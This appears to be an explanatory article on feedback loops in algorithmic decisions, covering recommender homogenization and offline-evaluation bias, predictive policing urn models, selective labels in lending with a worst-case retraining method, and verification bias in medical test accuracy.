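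Retraining also amplified the recommenders' effects on how evenly users' choices were spread over items. Chaney and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items are chosen equally often and approaches 1 when a single item gets nearly all the choices. Matrix factorization and content filtering homogenized users about equally, but matrix factorization spread choices less evenly. Similar homogenization can produce different levels of inequality because similar users can converge on their own niche or on the same few popular items as everyone else.

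Luck may partly determine which items become hits. *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops* (2022), another simulation of retraining, found that an item's popularity varied widely from run to run. An average over ten communities doesn't show this variation.

### Why old logs favour old recommenders

Engineers usually test a new recommender on a log of past choices before they try it on users. They hide some of those choices and count how many the new recommender predicts. This test can favour a recommender that resembles the one in use when the log was recorded.

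Suppose 1,000 viewers choose between two films, and 400 prefer film A while 600 prefer film B. Viewers whose favourite is at the top of the list always pick it, and half of the others also pick the top film. If the old recommender puts A at the top for everyone, A gets 400 choices from people who prefer it and 300 from people who prefer B. Engineers then use the log of these choices to test two new recommenders, one that suggests A to everyone and one that suggests B.

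| Top film when the service collected the log | Score for suggesting A | Score for suggesting B |
|---|---|---|
| A for everyone | 70% | 30% |
| B for everyone | 20% | 80% |
| A or B by coin toss | 45% | 55% |
| Viewers' actual preferences | 40% | 60% |

In the first service's log, the worse recommender appears far better. The second service's log has the two in the right order but exaggerates the gap. Tossing a coin for the top place also gives the right order but understates B's lead, because the top film still attracts some people who would have preferred the other one.

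Chaney and colleagues think this feedback affects published research. MovieLens uses collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's tastes from those of other users, so similar methods will probably do well on the site's widely used public datasets. Data from Douban, which displays popularity information, should favour algorithms that take popularity into account.

Engineers could avoid the problem by testing only on data from before the old recommender started. *Reducing Offline Evaluation Bias in Recommendation Systems* (2014) rejects this for a live service because it would discard new users and any changes in existing users' profiles. *Study of a bias in the offline evaluation of a recommendation algorithm* (2015) instead reweights the historical data, an approach related to inverse propensity weighting. In a preliminary trial, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting can raise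 utility and reduce homogenization when recommenders retrain repeatedly. They also advise services to log users' choices together with details of the recommender in use.

### Two years of simulated shopping and listening

In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) started from records of real users, unlike Chaney and colleagues, who simulated theirs. The records covered 1,021 Amazon customers with 1,448 items, and 366 users of the music service Last.fm with 9,254 artists. They wanted to explain why, in earlier studies, recommendations seemed to make each person's consumption more varied while concentrating everybody's consumption on fewer items.

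The simulation ran for 24 months after six months of real data. On each simulated day, users made as many purchases or plays as they had on that day in reality. For each one, there was a fixed probability, the adoption rate, that the user picked from the recommender's list of 20 items. Otherwise the user chose independently from a set that was 40% generally popular items, 40% personal favourites and 20% unfamiliar items. The researchers tested eight recommenders, retrained every month, at adoption rates of 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 100%, and ran each combination five times.

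They measured individual diversity with a Gini coefficient for each user, which is higher when the user's consumption is concentrated on fewer of the items they consume. At the end of the two years, listening on Last.fm was more varied at higher adoption rates for all eight recommenders. On Amazon the differences were small, and for some recommenders variety fell slightly at intermediate adoption rates. On its own, this comparison would suggest that recommendations broaden individual tastes, or at least don't narrow them much.

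Tracking the same users over time, however, shows that individual diversity fell throughout the 24 months, at every adoption rate and in both datasets. Users who relied more on recommendations started with more varied consumption, but it then narrowed in much the same way as everyone else's. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent diversification comes from looking only at the end.

The evidence that recommenders cause this narrowing is thin, because consumption also became less varied at an adoption rate of zero, where users never follow recommendations. The rule for independent choices could explain this, since it keeps offering users their own past favourites and updates that list every month. The measure itself may also contribute if, as its definition suggests, it counts everything a user has consumed so far. For example, if a listener always plays three artists with probabilities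 of 60%, 30% and 10%, the Gini coefficient can't be above 0.17 after three plays but will be near 0.33 after 100, even though the listener's tastes haven't changed.

The results for all users together depend much more on adoption. With a recommender called SpectralCF on the Amazon data, the Gini coefficient for total purchases was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everybody always did. Raising adoption from 20% to 80% increased purchases of the most popular item, coffee, by 36% and reduced purchases of electrical outlets by 86%. The average overlap between users' purchases more than doubled between zero and full adoption for the three most homogenizing recommenders. On Last.fm, it rose by at most about 15%.

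Much of the concentration on Amazon was probably there before the loop began. In accuracy tests on the initial data, SpectralCF's lists covered only 1.7% of the catalogue, or about 25 items. The other two of the three recommenders that concentrated purchases most sharply covered 4% and 7%, while the remaining five covered at least 39%. A recommender that shows everybody the same 25 items will concentrate purchases on them even without retraining. Running the simulation without retraining would show how much the loop adds.

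### Recommenders built on language models

Language models now act in the loop both as recommenders and as stand-ins for users. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used them in both roles in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* A generative recommender gives each product a short sequence of codes, from coarse to fine, and generates a recommendation one code at a time, much as a language model generates words. The researchers compared two such systems, TIGER and OneRec, with two traditional ones that score products directly. OneRec is built on a large language model.

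The simulated customers were language-model agents with profiles based on real Amazon shopping histories, about 4,900 for office products and 19,400 for toys and games. In each of 15 cycles, an agent saw five products and had to choose one, and the recommender then retrained on all the choices. The table shows the average Jaccard overlap between two customers' lists in the last cycle, and the Gini coefficient, which measures how unequally the toy recommendations were spread across products.

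| Recommender | Type | Overlap, office products | Overlap, toys | Gini, toys, first to last cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | Traditional | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.598 to 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec | Traditional | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.569 to 0.760 |
| TIGER | Generative | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.933 to 0.970 |
| OneRec | Generative | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.903 to 0.916 |

If every pair of customers overlapped equally, an overlap of 0.223 would mean that each pair shared almost two products out of five, and 0.064 would mean that they shared fewer than one. Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders are generally less prone to narrowing. The results for office products support this, but for toys OneRec finished with the highest overlap of the four systems. Both generative systems also spread their toy recommendations less evenly than the traditional ones in every cycle. Each setting was run only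 once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

The codes show some narrowing that product counts can miss. For office products, the ten most common opening codes accounted for 27% of TIGER's recommendations in the first cycle and 87% in the last. TIGER still varied the finer codes, but within fewer broad groups of products. Larger models kept a wider range of codes. At the end of the toy simulation, a version of OneRec with 3 billion parameters used 129 opening codes, compared with 63 for one with 0.5 billion.

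*EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) tested three other uses of language models: inventing extra user choices to train on, writing profiles of users and items, and making the recommendations directly. Each was run for five periods on data about films, books and local businesses. In the main experiment, the simulation logged the recommended items as consumed, without anyone choosing them, and retrained on them. Park and colleagues describe this as a stress test, not a realistic deployment.

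The first two uses pushed recommendations towards items more popular than those users had actually consumed. Direct recommendation mostly avoided this, but between 4% and 13% of its suggestions were for items that weren't in the data, such as a business called "BistroChili's". The written profiles were often wrong too. On the film data, they gave the wrong occupation for 93% of users, describing many of them as film critics. That error rate was no lower after repeated rounds, and the log of films contained nothing that would correct a made-up job.

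Park and colleagues also divided film users into two groups according to how the direct recommender represented them internally. The distance between the groups' centres grew from 3.73 to 9.29 over the five periods. Some growth is to be expected, because they chose the groups to fit the final period and then traced them backwards. Still, the same procedure showed a much weaker trend, or none, in a conventional recommender.

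### Experiments on real platforms

Results from experiments with real users are less alarming. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one on the furniture site Wayfair, in which 95% of customers got personalized recommendations and 5% got a list based on popularity. Personalization made searches and sales more diverse across the site as a whole. This is compatible with Chaney and colleagues' simulation, where the popularity ranking homogenized users more than any other recommender. Almost any personalized system will seem to increase diversity when compared with a list of bestsellers. The survey also describes a recommender of recently viewed products that reduced the diversity of total sales but had no effect on individual customers.

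*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports a randomized experiment on podcast recommendations with about 900,000 Spotify premium users in 17 countries. Personalized recommendations reduced the diversity of the average person's podcast listening by 11.5% but increased diversity across all users by 6%. People settled into narrower niches that differed from one another, the reverse of the pattern Barlacchi and colleagues set out to explain. The recommendations also changed what people played in parts of the app outside the experiment, so a log of searches or other unprompted choices may still reflect the recommender's influence.

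Aridor and colleagues, who all worked for Netflix at the time, ran the largest experiment. For 60 days in early 2025, some of 8.56 million subscribers kept the existing recommender while the rest got each improvement as Netflix released it. The improvements reduced concentration, as measured by the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. This index is the sum of the squares of each title's share, so it is 0.5 if two titles split everything equally and 0.1 if ten do. It fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. The gains went to moderately popular titles, those between the bottom half and the top 5%.

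These effects are small, but users were no worse off by the measures Netflix used. Viewing hours rose by 0.37%, and the number of different titles the average subscriber played rose by 1.2%. Aridor and colleagues attribute the results to how much data each title generates. A recommender suggests hits when it can't predict who would like a less popular title, and a better recommender needs less data to find the right audience. Titles in the bottom half gained little, probably because so few people play them that even the improved system had too little data to learn from.

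Simulations tend to find more concentration partly because simulated users have few ways to refuse a bad list. They must pick something each round, pick one of five products, or consume whatever the system recommends. A Netflix subscriber can search for something else or turn the television off, so a hit recommended to the wrong person may not get played.

Simulations also assume that engineers retrain the same algorithm indefinitely, when in practice they replace it. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) fitted a statistical model of choice to the viewing of two million Netflix users in the United States. They estimate that going back to matrix factorization, which Netflix used about ten years earlier, would reduce engagement by 4% and make viewing less diverse. A popularity ranking would reduce engagement by 12% and also make viewing less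 diverse. Random recommendations would reduce engagement by 16% and barely increase diversity.

The third assumption in Chaney and colleagues' model is that users already know almost exactly what each item is worth to them. A recommender can then help only by moving good items up the list. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022), a field experiment on MovieLens, found that recommendations also changed people's beliefs about films and led them to seek more information. The recommendations increased viewing by more than exposure alone could explain.

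The field experiments don't refute the simulations, though, because they compare one kind of recommendation with another over a limited period. None of them varied whether the recommender trained on data it had influenced. The Netflix subscribers in both groups also had viewing histories shaped by earlier recommenders. An improved algorithm could reduce concentration over 60 days while retraining slowly increased it in both groups, and a comparison between the groups would detect only the first effect.

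Zielnicki and colleagues also estimate how much of a recorded play is due to the recommendation, which algorithmic confounding obscures. They compare the probability that a user watches a title the system recommended to them with the probability that an average user watches it without a recommendation. The system's selection of people who were more likely to watch anyway accounts for 51% of the difference. Another 7% is the effect a recommendation would have on anybody, and the remaining 42% comes from selecting people on whom it has an unusually large effect. An engineer who read every play as a sign of existing taste would therefore be wrong about nearly half of the difference. These figures rely on the assumption that no unrecorded cause affects both what Netflix recommends and what people watch. To check the model, they randomly varied how prominent different categories were and measured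 which titles gained or lost viewers. The model's predictions correlated with the results at 0.86.

### Random videos in a live feed

A platform can also randomize individual recommendations. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) did this on Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with more than 300 million daily users. For about two weeks in April and May 2022, the app randomly chose some of the video lists it prepared for selected users. In each chosen list, it replaced a random video with one drawn with equal probability from a pool of 7,583. The users didn't know about the replacements. The app recorded 12 kinds of response, including clicks, likes and viewing time.

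The resulting dataset contains 1,186,059 random showings to 27,285 users, about 43 each, alongside roughly 322 million ordinary interactions. These users were scrolling through their feeds, unlike the people in Yahoo! R3 and Coat, who rated random items because researchers asked them to. Older datasets from live services have more random showings but cover far fewer items. One from Yahoo contains 46 million showings of 271 news articles, and the Open Bandit dataset has 2.7 million random showings of 80 items. Neither identifies users, so researchers can't connect a response to the same person's earlier behaviour.

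The videos were randomized, but the sample was limited in other ways. Gao and colleagues started with more than 200,000 users and kept only those who had seen at least ten random videos, which favours people who use the app a lot. The pool of random videos was also tiny compared with the 32 million videos in the ordinary records, so nearly all of the catalogue had no chance of being shown at random.

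Gao and colleagues released the data so that others could test recommenders, but didn't report how responses to random videos differed from responses to recommended ones. Showing items at random can correct a test of a recommender at one point in time, but measuring the loop would take a longer experiment. A platform could train one copy of a recommender on its full log and another only on responses to random items, keep retraining both for months, and show their recommendations to separate groups of users. The second copy would have much less data, so a fair comparison would also need a third copy, trained on an equally small sample of the full log.

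## Police patrols and loans: learning only where the system has acted

Netflix can log a subscriber's choice of a film it never recommended, but the police have no record of a drug deal that no officer sees and no resident reports. Police records therefore depend partly on where officers go, and predictive policing software uses those records to suggest where they should go next.

### Drug crime in Oakland

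PredPol was one of the largest sellers of predictive policing software in the United States. Its published algorithm adapts a method from earthquake science. Each small area of a city has a background crime rate, and every recorded incident temporarily raises the predicted rate, much as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks. The areas with the highest predicted rates get extra patrols the next day.

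Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran that algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate what the records missed, they combined a synthetic population of the city with a national survey of drug use. Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal in the two groups.

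That result involves no feedback loop, because the algorithm received the same historical records whatever it predicted. To add a loop, Lum and Isaac raised the number of recorded crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent patrols, then fed the extra records back into the algorithm. The gap between the predictions for targeted areas and for the rest of the city kept widening.

They assumed the 20%, so the simulation shows how a loop could work but not how strong a real one would be. The Markup (2021), a news site that investigates technology, also points out that the study used no actual PredPol predictions. Another objection is that the estimates place drug use at home, but people also take drugs elsewhere. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession.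 The loop doesn't depend on the drug-use estimates.

### Balls in an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced the loop to a model simple enough to solve. One officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn contains a red ball for each recorded incident in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day has three steps:

1. The officer draws a ball and puts it back. Red means a patrol in A, and black means a patrol in B.
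2. The officer discovers an incident with a probability equal to that area's crime rate.
3. After a discovery, the officer adds one ball of that area's colour. Otherwise the urn stays the same.

The share of red balls is both A's share of recorded crime and its chance of getting the next patrol. Ideally, it would also match A's share of actual crime.

Suppose the two areas have equal crime rates, so each should get half of the patrols. If the urn starts with *n* red balls and *m* black ones, the share of red balls settles at a random value drawn from a Beta(*n*, *m*) distribution. The crime rate affects only how long this takes. With one ball of each colour at the start, every long-run share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. With six red and four black, the long-run share averages 60%, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points.

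An area's average share of patrols always equals its starting share of the balls, and a longer starting record only keeps the urn closer to that share. An area that starts with 200 times as many balls as another area with the same crime rate will, on average, receive 99.5% of the patrols.

If the crime rates differ even slightly, all the patrols eventually go to the area with more crime. With rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, B should get 52% of the patrols. B supplies 52.4% of the new balls when half the balls are black, and 90.8% when 90% are black. Its share of the new balls is always slightly above its share of the old ones, so its share of the total keeps rising towards 100%.

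With rates this close, B's share would take extremely long to approach its limit. With ten balls of each colour at the start and no luck involved, it would take about 37 years of daily patrols to reach 60%. Luck in the early draws would typically move the share by about ten percentage points in either direction. Over any period that matters to a police department, the 10% and 11% areas would behave much like two equal ones, and the patrols would mostly reflect the starting record and early luck. Larger differences in crime rates produce the runaway sooner.

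The urn goes wrong because balls are added based on the number of incidents discovered, with no adjustment for the number of visits. If 1,000 visits to A produce 100 incidents and 100 visits to B produce 11, A gets about nine times as many new balls, even though a visit to B is more likely to find a crime. Positivity holds because both areas always have some chance of a patrol, but the urn's update doesn't correct for the difference between those chances.

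### What residents' reports change

Residents report incidents wherever the officer happens to be, which weakens the runaway. Let *w* be the weight of reports in the record and 1 − *w* the weight of discoveries. If A is the area with less crime, its long-run share of patrols is

(1 + *κ*)/2 − √( ((1 + *κ*)/2)² − *sκ* ),

where *s* is A's true share of crime. The quantity *κ* is *w* times the two areas' combined rate of reports, divided by 1 − *w* times the difference between their rates of discovery.

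Ensign and colleagues took the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents and used Lum and Isaac's data to estimate their true rates at 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. The first area should therefore get 56.7% of the patrols. The formula gives these long-run shares:

| Weight on residents' reports | Patrols sent to the first area |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 100% | 56.7% |

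Even a small weight on reports reduces the error a lot, because reports keep adding balls for the area that patrols have mostly left. But the error disappears only if discoveries are given no weight.

The formula also assumes that residents report the same proportion of crime in both areas. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) cites US government figures showing that victims reported less than half of violent and property crimes in 2022. An earlier government report found that Black, Latino and lower-income victims were more likely to report a crime than white and higher-income victims. An urn filled only with reports would reproduce these differences.

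### Discarding records to correct them

In Ensign and colleagues' correction, the officer draws a second ball after discovering an incident and records the incident only if the two colours differ.

If A gets 90% of the patrols, the daily chance of adding a red ball is now 0.9 × (A's crime rate) × 0.1, and the chance of adding a black one is 0.1 × (B's crime rate) × 0.9. Each is 0.09 times that area's crime rate, so balls are added in proportion to actual crime. This proportionality holds for any other split.

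This is a version of inverse propensity weighting. The officer discards nine-tenths of A's incidents and one-tenth of B's, rather than giving A's less weight. The urn sets the propensities, so they are known. The drawback is that this loses data. With equal crime rates and a 90–10 split, the officer discards 82% of all discoveries. If the record also includes residents' reports, the filter applies only to discoveries, and the officer keeps every report from the area without a patrol.

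In simulations with the Oakland data, the urn started with one ball for each past incident, 609 for the first area and 379 for the second. Over 1,000 simulated days, the ordinary urn moved towards sending every patrol to the first area, while the corrected urn approached the right share for that area, 56.7%. A harder test paired the first area with a randomly chosen one that had only 7 recorded incidents. The corrected urn still approached the right split, even though the starting record favoured the first area by 87 to 1 and its estimated true rate was only 1.6 times as high.

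The researchers then filtered the incidents going into PredPol's algorithm, without changing the algorithm. Without the filter, patrol shares varied wildly from run to run. Adding it made them fluctuate around the correct values, though still with a lot of noise.

The correction relies on officers discovering crime at its true rate in both areas. If they search more people in A and so find a larger proportion of its crime, the corrected urn converges on the ratio of discoveries per visit, which overstates A's share. Ensign and colleagues warn that their solutions may not work if this assumption fails.

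### The developers' reply

PredPol's developers replied in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018), which analysed arrests from a field experiment. They point out that systems like theirs mostly use crimes that victims report, such as burglary and car theft. A loop could still form, but it would send patrols towards places where people were calling for help.

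The experiment took place in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. A random draw decided whether they got the algorithm's map or a human analyst's, and the officers didn't know which. At average levels of patrolling, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts'. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, describes the difference as statistically significant, but the developers' 2018 paper says the estimates are too imprecise to conclude that the algorithm did better.

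The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled when the algorithm chose them, but more crimes occurred there too, so arrests per crime stayed about the same in two divisions and fell in the third.

This is good evidence that switching from analysts to the algorithm didn't change who got arrested in those divisions. As Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge, it can't show whether the arrests were already biased, since the analysts' maps could have had the same bias. The trial also wasn't designed to detect a feedback loop. The algorithm and the analysts took turns at random in the same divisions, so any distortion that built up in the crime records could have affected both. The doubling of arrests inside the boxes would matter a great deal if a system were trained on arrests.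 The developers say that "pessimism may be warranted" if the inputs change to arrests or to crimes that officers have discretion over.

On the HRDAG page, Lum answers that crime reports are uneven too, and that the algorithm would make even representative data unrepresentative. The second point holds only if patrols change which crimes get recorded. They clearly do for drug possession, which usually has no victim to report it. A burglary victim may call the police whether or not a patrol car is nearby, so the feedback loop is probably much weaker for burglary.

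### Predictions that patrols might prevent

Patrols can also deter crime, which makes a prediction hard to check. If officers visit a box and no burglary follows, the prediction may have been wrong, or the visit may have prevented the burglary. In the terms used for ratings, the patrol can change both the entry and the chance of observing it.

The Markup tried to avoid this problem by testing predictions for places that officers hadn't visited. It asked 38 police departments for patrol records, and only Plainfield, New Jersey, supplied more than a day's worth. The software produced 23,760 predictions for Plainfield during most of 2018, and officers visited only 129 of the locations. City officials said even those visits were coincidences, because the department never used the software to direct patrols.

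Plainfield is therefore an unusually good place to test the predictions, because they had almost no influence on the evidence. Fewer than 100 of the 23,631 remaining predictions matched a reported crime of the predicted type in the predicted place and shift, a success rate below 0.5%. The rate is low partly because the software made about 80 predictions a day in a city that never recorded more than 22 crimes of all types in a day. A fair test of the software would compare its predictions with the same number of boxes chosen at random or by an analyst, but The Markup's figures don't include that comparison.

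Los Angeles also had trouble measuring the effect. In March 2019, its inspector general found the police department's data inadequate for judging what specific programs did to crime, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime*. The department dropped PredPol in April 2020, and BuzzFeed News reported that the police chief gave the financial strain of the pandemic as the reason, not activists' concerns. PredPol became Geolitica in 2021, and in 2023 Wired reported that the company would close at the end of that year. SoundThinking, another police technology company, hired Geolitica's engineers and arranged to buy some of its intellectual property, but told The Markup that the purchase included no crime prediction code.

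Predictive policing has continued without PredPol. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, published in July 2026, reports mixed results from predicting where crime will happen and distinguishes such systems from those that try to predict who will commit it. A September 2026 story on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page, citing the news site 404 Media, describes US Border Patrol units that analyse people's financial activity to help local police decide which drivers to stop. When police don't stop a car, such a system gets no evidence about what a search would have found.

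### Loans that nobody made

A lender has the same gap in its evidence. It knows the income and credit history of every applicant, but it learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. Statisticians use the term *selective labels* for outcomes that become known only when an earlier decision went one way. Bail decisions also produce selective labels, because a court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if it releases them.

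In the urn model, a random draw decides which area to patrol, so both areas always have some chance of being chosen. Many lenders instead use a score and a fixed cut-off. Applicants above the cut-off have a propensity of 1 and those below it have a propensity of 0, so no weighting can make the approved applicants represent the rejected ones. Defaults show the lender which approvals were mistakes, but its records don't show which rejected applicants would have repaid.

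Selective labels can also hide unfairness. Suppose two groups each include 100 applicants who would repay. The lender approves 80 of them in one group and 20 in the other, a gap of 60 percentage points. If an auditor looks only at people who received loans and repaid them, the approval rate is 100% in both groups. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that the gap is always zero when calculated from accepted applicants alone, however unfair the lender is.

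### Retraining on the people who got in

A second paper by the same researchers, *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), examines what happens when a lender keeps retraining its model on accepted applicants. *Performative prediction* means that using a model changes the population it makes predictions about, for example because a refusal damages someone's credit score. A model is stable if it is the best one for the population that results from using it. Juan Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020 that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if the population reacts mildly enough and the lender eventually sees everybody's outcome.

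Valdrighi and colleagues use a counterexample to show that retraining can fail badly without the second condition, even if the population never changes. Every applicant in the example would repay. Each has one recorded feature, *x*, which is −1 for 90% of applicants and +1 for the other 10%. The model has one adjustable number, *θ*, between 0 and some maximum *B*. It calculates the score *θx*, converts it to a predicted probability of repayment, 1/(1 + e^(−*θx*)), and accepts everyone with a score of at least zero.

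If the lender could see every outcome, training would minimize the average loss, where ln is the natural logarithm:

0.9 × ln(1 + e^*θ*) + 0.1 × ln(1 + e^(−*θ*)).

This increases with *θ* throughout the allowed range, so the best choice is *θ* = 0. Every score is then zero, and the lender accepts everyone.

If the lender starts with any *θ* above zero, the 90% of applicants with *x* = −1 have negative scores and get no loan. The other 10% have *x* = +1 and all repay, so the loss on the available data is ln(1 + e^(−*θ*)), which falls as *θ* rises. Retraining therefore sets *θ* to its maximum, *B*, as far from the right answer as the range allows. Further retraining leaves it there, because the same 10% keep getting loans and repaying them.

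With *B* = 5, the final model gives 90% of applicants less than a 1% chance of repaying, although all of them would repay. For the people who get loans, it predicts a 99.3% chance, which is very close to the truth, so the model would look excellent if it were checked against the lender's loan book.

The example is artificial. The model has no constant term, so it can't predict that everybody is likely to repay, and the allowed range of *θ* excludes negative values, which would fit the population better. A more flexible model might avoid this failure, but the example shows that no general guarantee is possible for retraining on accepted applicants alone.

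### Preparing for the worst case

Valdrighi and colleagues propose including rejected applicants in training without assuming whether they would have repaid. The lender has to supply a range for each rejected applicant's probability of repayment, from a lower limit *l* to an upper limit *u*. A range of 0 to 1 is always valid but contains no information.

For a given prediction, the expected loss on an applicant changes linearly with the true probability of repayment, so it is highest at either *l* or *u*. The method approximates the larger of those two losses with a smooth formula whose value is slightly higher. For accepted applicants, it instead uses the loss from the actual outcome. Retraining then minimizes the total loss.

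The counterexample shows what this achieves. With *B* = 5 and no information about the rejected applicants, the three ways of training give these results:

| Training data | *θ* | Prediction for *x* = −1 | Prediction for *x* = +1 | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's outcome | 0 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Accepted applicants only | 5 | 0.7% | 99.3% | 10% |
| Accepted applicants, plus worst case for the rest | 0.11 | 47% | 53% | 10% |

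The worst-case method sets *θ* close to its correct value and no longer predicts that most applicants will almost certainly fail to repay. But their scores are still just below zero, so the lender rejects the same people as before. It would accept them if it had some information about them. For example, if it knew that their chance of repaying was at least 50%, the method would set *θ* to exactly zero.

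The paper's guarantee concerns the distance between models, not the number of people wrongly rejected. For the kind of model in the example, one worst-case update differs from an update with every outcome known by at most

(*R*/*γ*) × (share of applicants rejected) × (average width of their ranges),

where *R* is a limit on the size of an applicant's features and *γ* measures how sharply the loss curves. If the lender rejects 40% of applicants and the ranges average 10 percentage points, the last two factors multiply to 0.04, compared with 0.4 if the ranges run from 0 to 1.

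Under the conditions of the 2020 theorem, these differences can't build up without limit over repeated retraining. Each update with full information would shrink the distance to the stable model to at most a fixed fraction *η* of what it was. This limits the long-run distance to the largest one-step difference divided by 1 − *η*. With *η* = 0.5, the long-run distance is at most twice the largest one-step difference. The proof shows that the updates end up within that distance of the stable model, but not that they settle on one model.

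The lender can narrow the ranges by comparing rejected applicants with similar accepted ones. This requires assuming a limit on how much the chance of repayment can change between applicants, such as 15 percentage points for each unit of difference in their recorded features. Under that limit, if accepted applicants of a certain type have a 60% chance of repaying, a rejected applicant two units away must have a chance between 30% and 90%. The ranges can narrow further as successive models accept different kinds of people.

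### The lending experiment

Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method on simulated applicants based on US credit score data. In each of 400 rounds, 100,000 people applied, and the lender accepted those whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 50%. Credit scores then rose for people who were more likely than not to repay and fell for the others, and the changes were larger for people with higher predicted chances. Training also included a penalty for differences between the average scores of Black and white applicants.

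By the end, the ranges for rejected applicants were about 8 percentage points wide, from 16% to 24% on average. The worst-case method performed almost as well as a lender who could see every outcome, and its model was closer to the stable one than any rival's. Training only on accepted applicants left the model farther from the stable one, and adding data from earlier rounds barely helped. The doubly robust estimator, which combines guesses with propensity weights, produced predictions that diverged. It requires every propensity to be above zero, so the researchers had to substitute the model's predicted chances of repayment for the real propensities.

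These results are for a lender who already knows the correct limit on how quickly repayment can change. Under a fixed cut-off, the lender can't learn that limit from accepted applicants, because two populations could behave identically above the cut-off and very differently below it. Setting the limit 50% too high increased the distance to the stable model from 0.21 to 0.28. Setting it 50% too low narrowed the ranges, which reduced the distance to 0.16, but the guarantee may then fail because a range that is too narrow can miss the true value.

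The researchers also estimated the limit by accepting 2,000 applicants at random. The estimate was 0.287, nearly twice the true value of 0.15, partly because the method is designed to overestimate. The distance to the stable model rose to 0.36, but the average loss increased by only 0.001.

The lender can also use random loans to measure directly how often people it would normally reject repay. If 1,000 of the 2,000 loans went to such people and 20% of them repaid, the lender could estimate the group's repayment rate to within about 2.5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. It would not have to assume anything about how similar they were to the applicants it usually accepts, but it would have to absorb about 800 defaults.

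## Medical tests: when the result decides who gets the definitive check

Doctors face the same problem as lenders when the definitive check for a disease is expensive, painful or risky. A biopsy can settle whether a woman has breast cancer, but doctors mostly take biopsies from women whose mammograms look suspicious. They soon learn which suspicious mammograms were false alarms, but much less about the cancers that mammograms missed.

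Two numbers describe a test's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of ill people who test positive, and specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative. *Verification bias* is the error in these measurements that arises when the test result influences who gets the definitive check.

### One test and 1,000 people

Suppose 100 of 1,000 people are ill. A test finds 70 of them and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 healthy people, so its true sensitivity is 70% and its true specificity is 90%. Doctors then give the definitive check to everyone who tested positive, but to only one in ten of those who tested negative.

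| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, checked | 70 | 90 |
| Negative, checked | 3 | 81 |
| Negative, not checked | 27 | 729 |

The doctors can fill in only the first two rows. From these, they calculate a sensitivity of 70/73, or 96%, and a specificity of 81/171, or 47%. The test seems to find almost every ill person but clear fewer than half of the healthy ones. Both estimates are wrong because they leave out the bottom row, which contains most of the ill people the test missed and most of the healthy people it correctly cleared.

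Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It relies on the fact that doctors chose whom to check by looking at the test result. Among people with the same result, the checked ones should therefore be typical. Of the 84 checked negatives, 3 are ill, so about 3/84 of all 840 negatives should be ill, which is 30 people. The corrected sensitivity is

(positives × share ill among checked positives) / (the same + negatives × share ill among checked negatives),

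which is 70/(70 + 30), or 70%. The same step gives 810 healthy negatives and a specificity of 90%. This is inverse propensity weighting with two propensities: each checked positive counts once and each checked negative counts ten times.

The correction assumes that, among people with the same test result, those who are ill are as likely to be checked as those who are not. Statisticians describe the unchecked outcomes as "missing at random" given the test result. Researchers can make this assumption more plausible by also grouping people by age or other recorded facts.

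The correction fails if doctors decide whom to check using something that nobody recorded. Suppose they again check 84 people who tested negative, but worrying symptoms lead them to pick 9 who are ill and 75 who are healthy. The raw sensitivity is now 70/79, or 89%. The correction multiplies the 9 by ten, which gives an estimate of 90 missed cases and a sensitivity of 70/160, or 44%. The true figure is still 70%, so the corrected estimate is further off than the raw one.

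### When nobody checks the negatives

If doctors check no negatives, the correction can't be applied because there are no checked negatives to scale up. The test's sensitivity could then be anywhere from 7.7% (70/910), if all 840 people who tested negative are ill, to 100%, if they are all healthy. The test results alone can't exclude the lowest figure, though nobody would believe it.

Economists call this approach partial identification, which means reporting the range of answers that the data allow. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that, for a simple proportion, the range is as wide as the share of outcomes that are missing. In the example, between 7% and 91% of the 1,000 people are ill, and the 84-point gap is the share who tested negative. Testing a million people in the same way wouldn't narrow the range.

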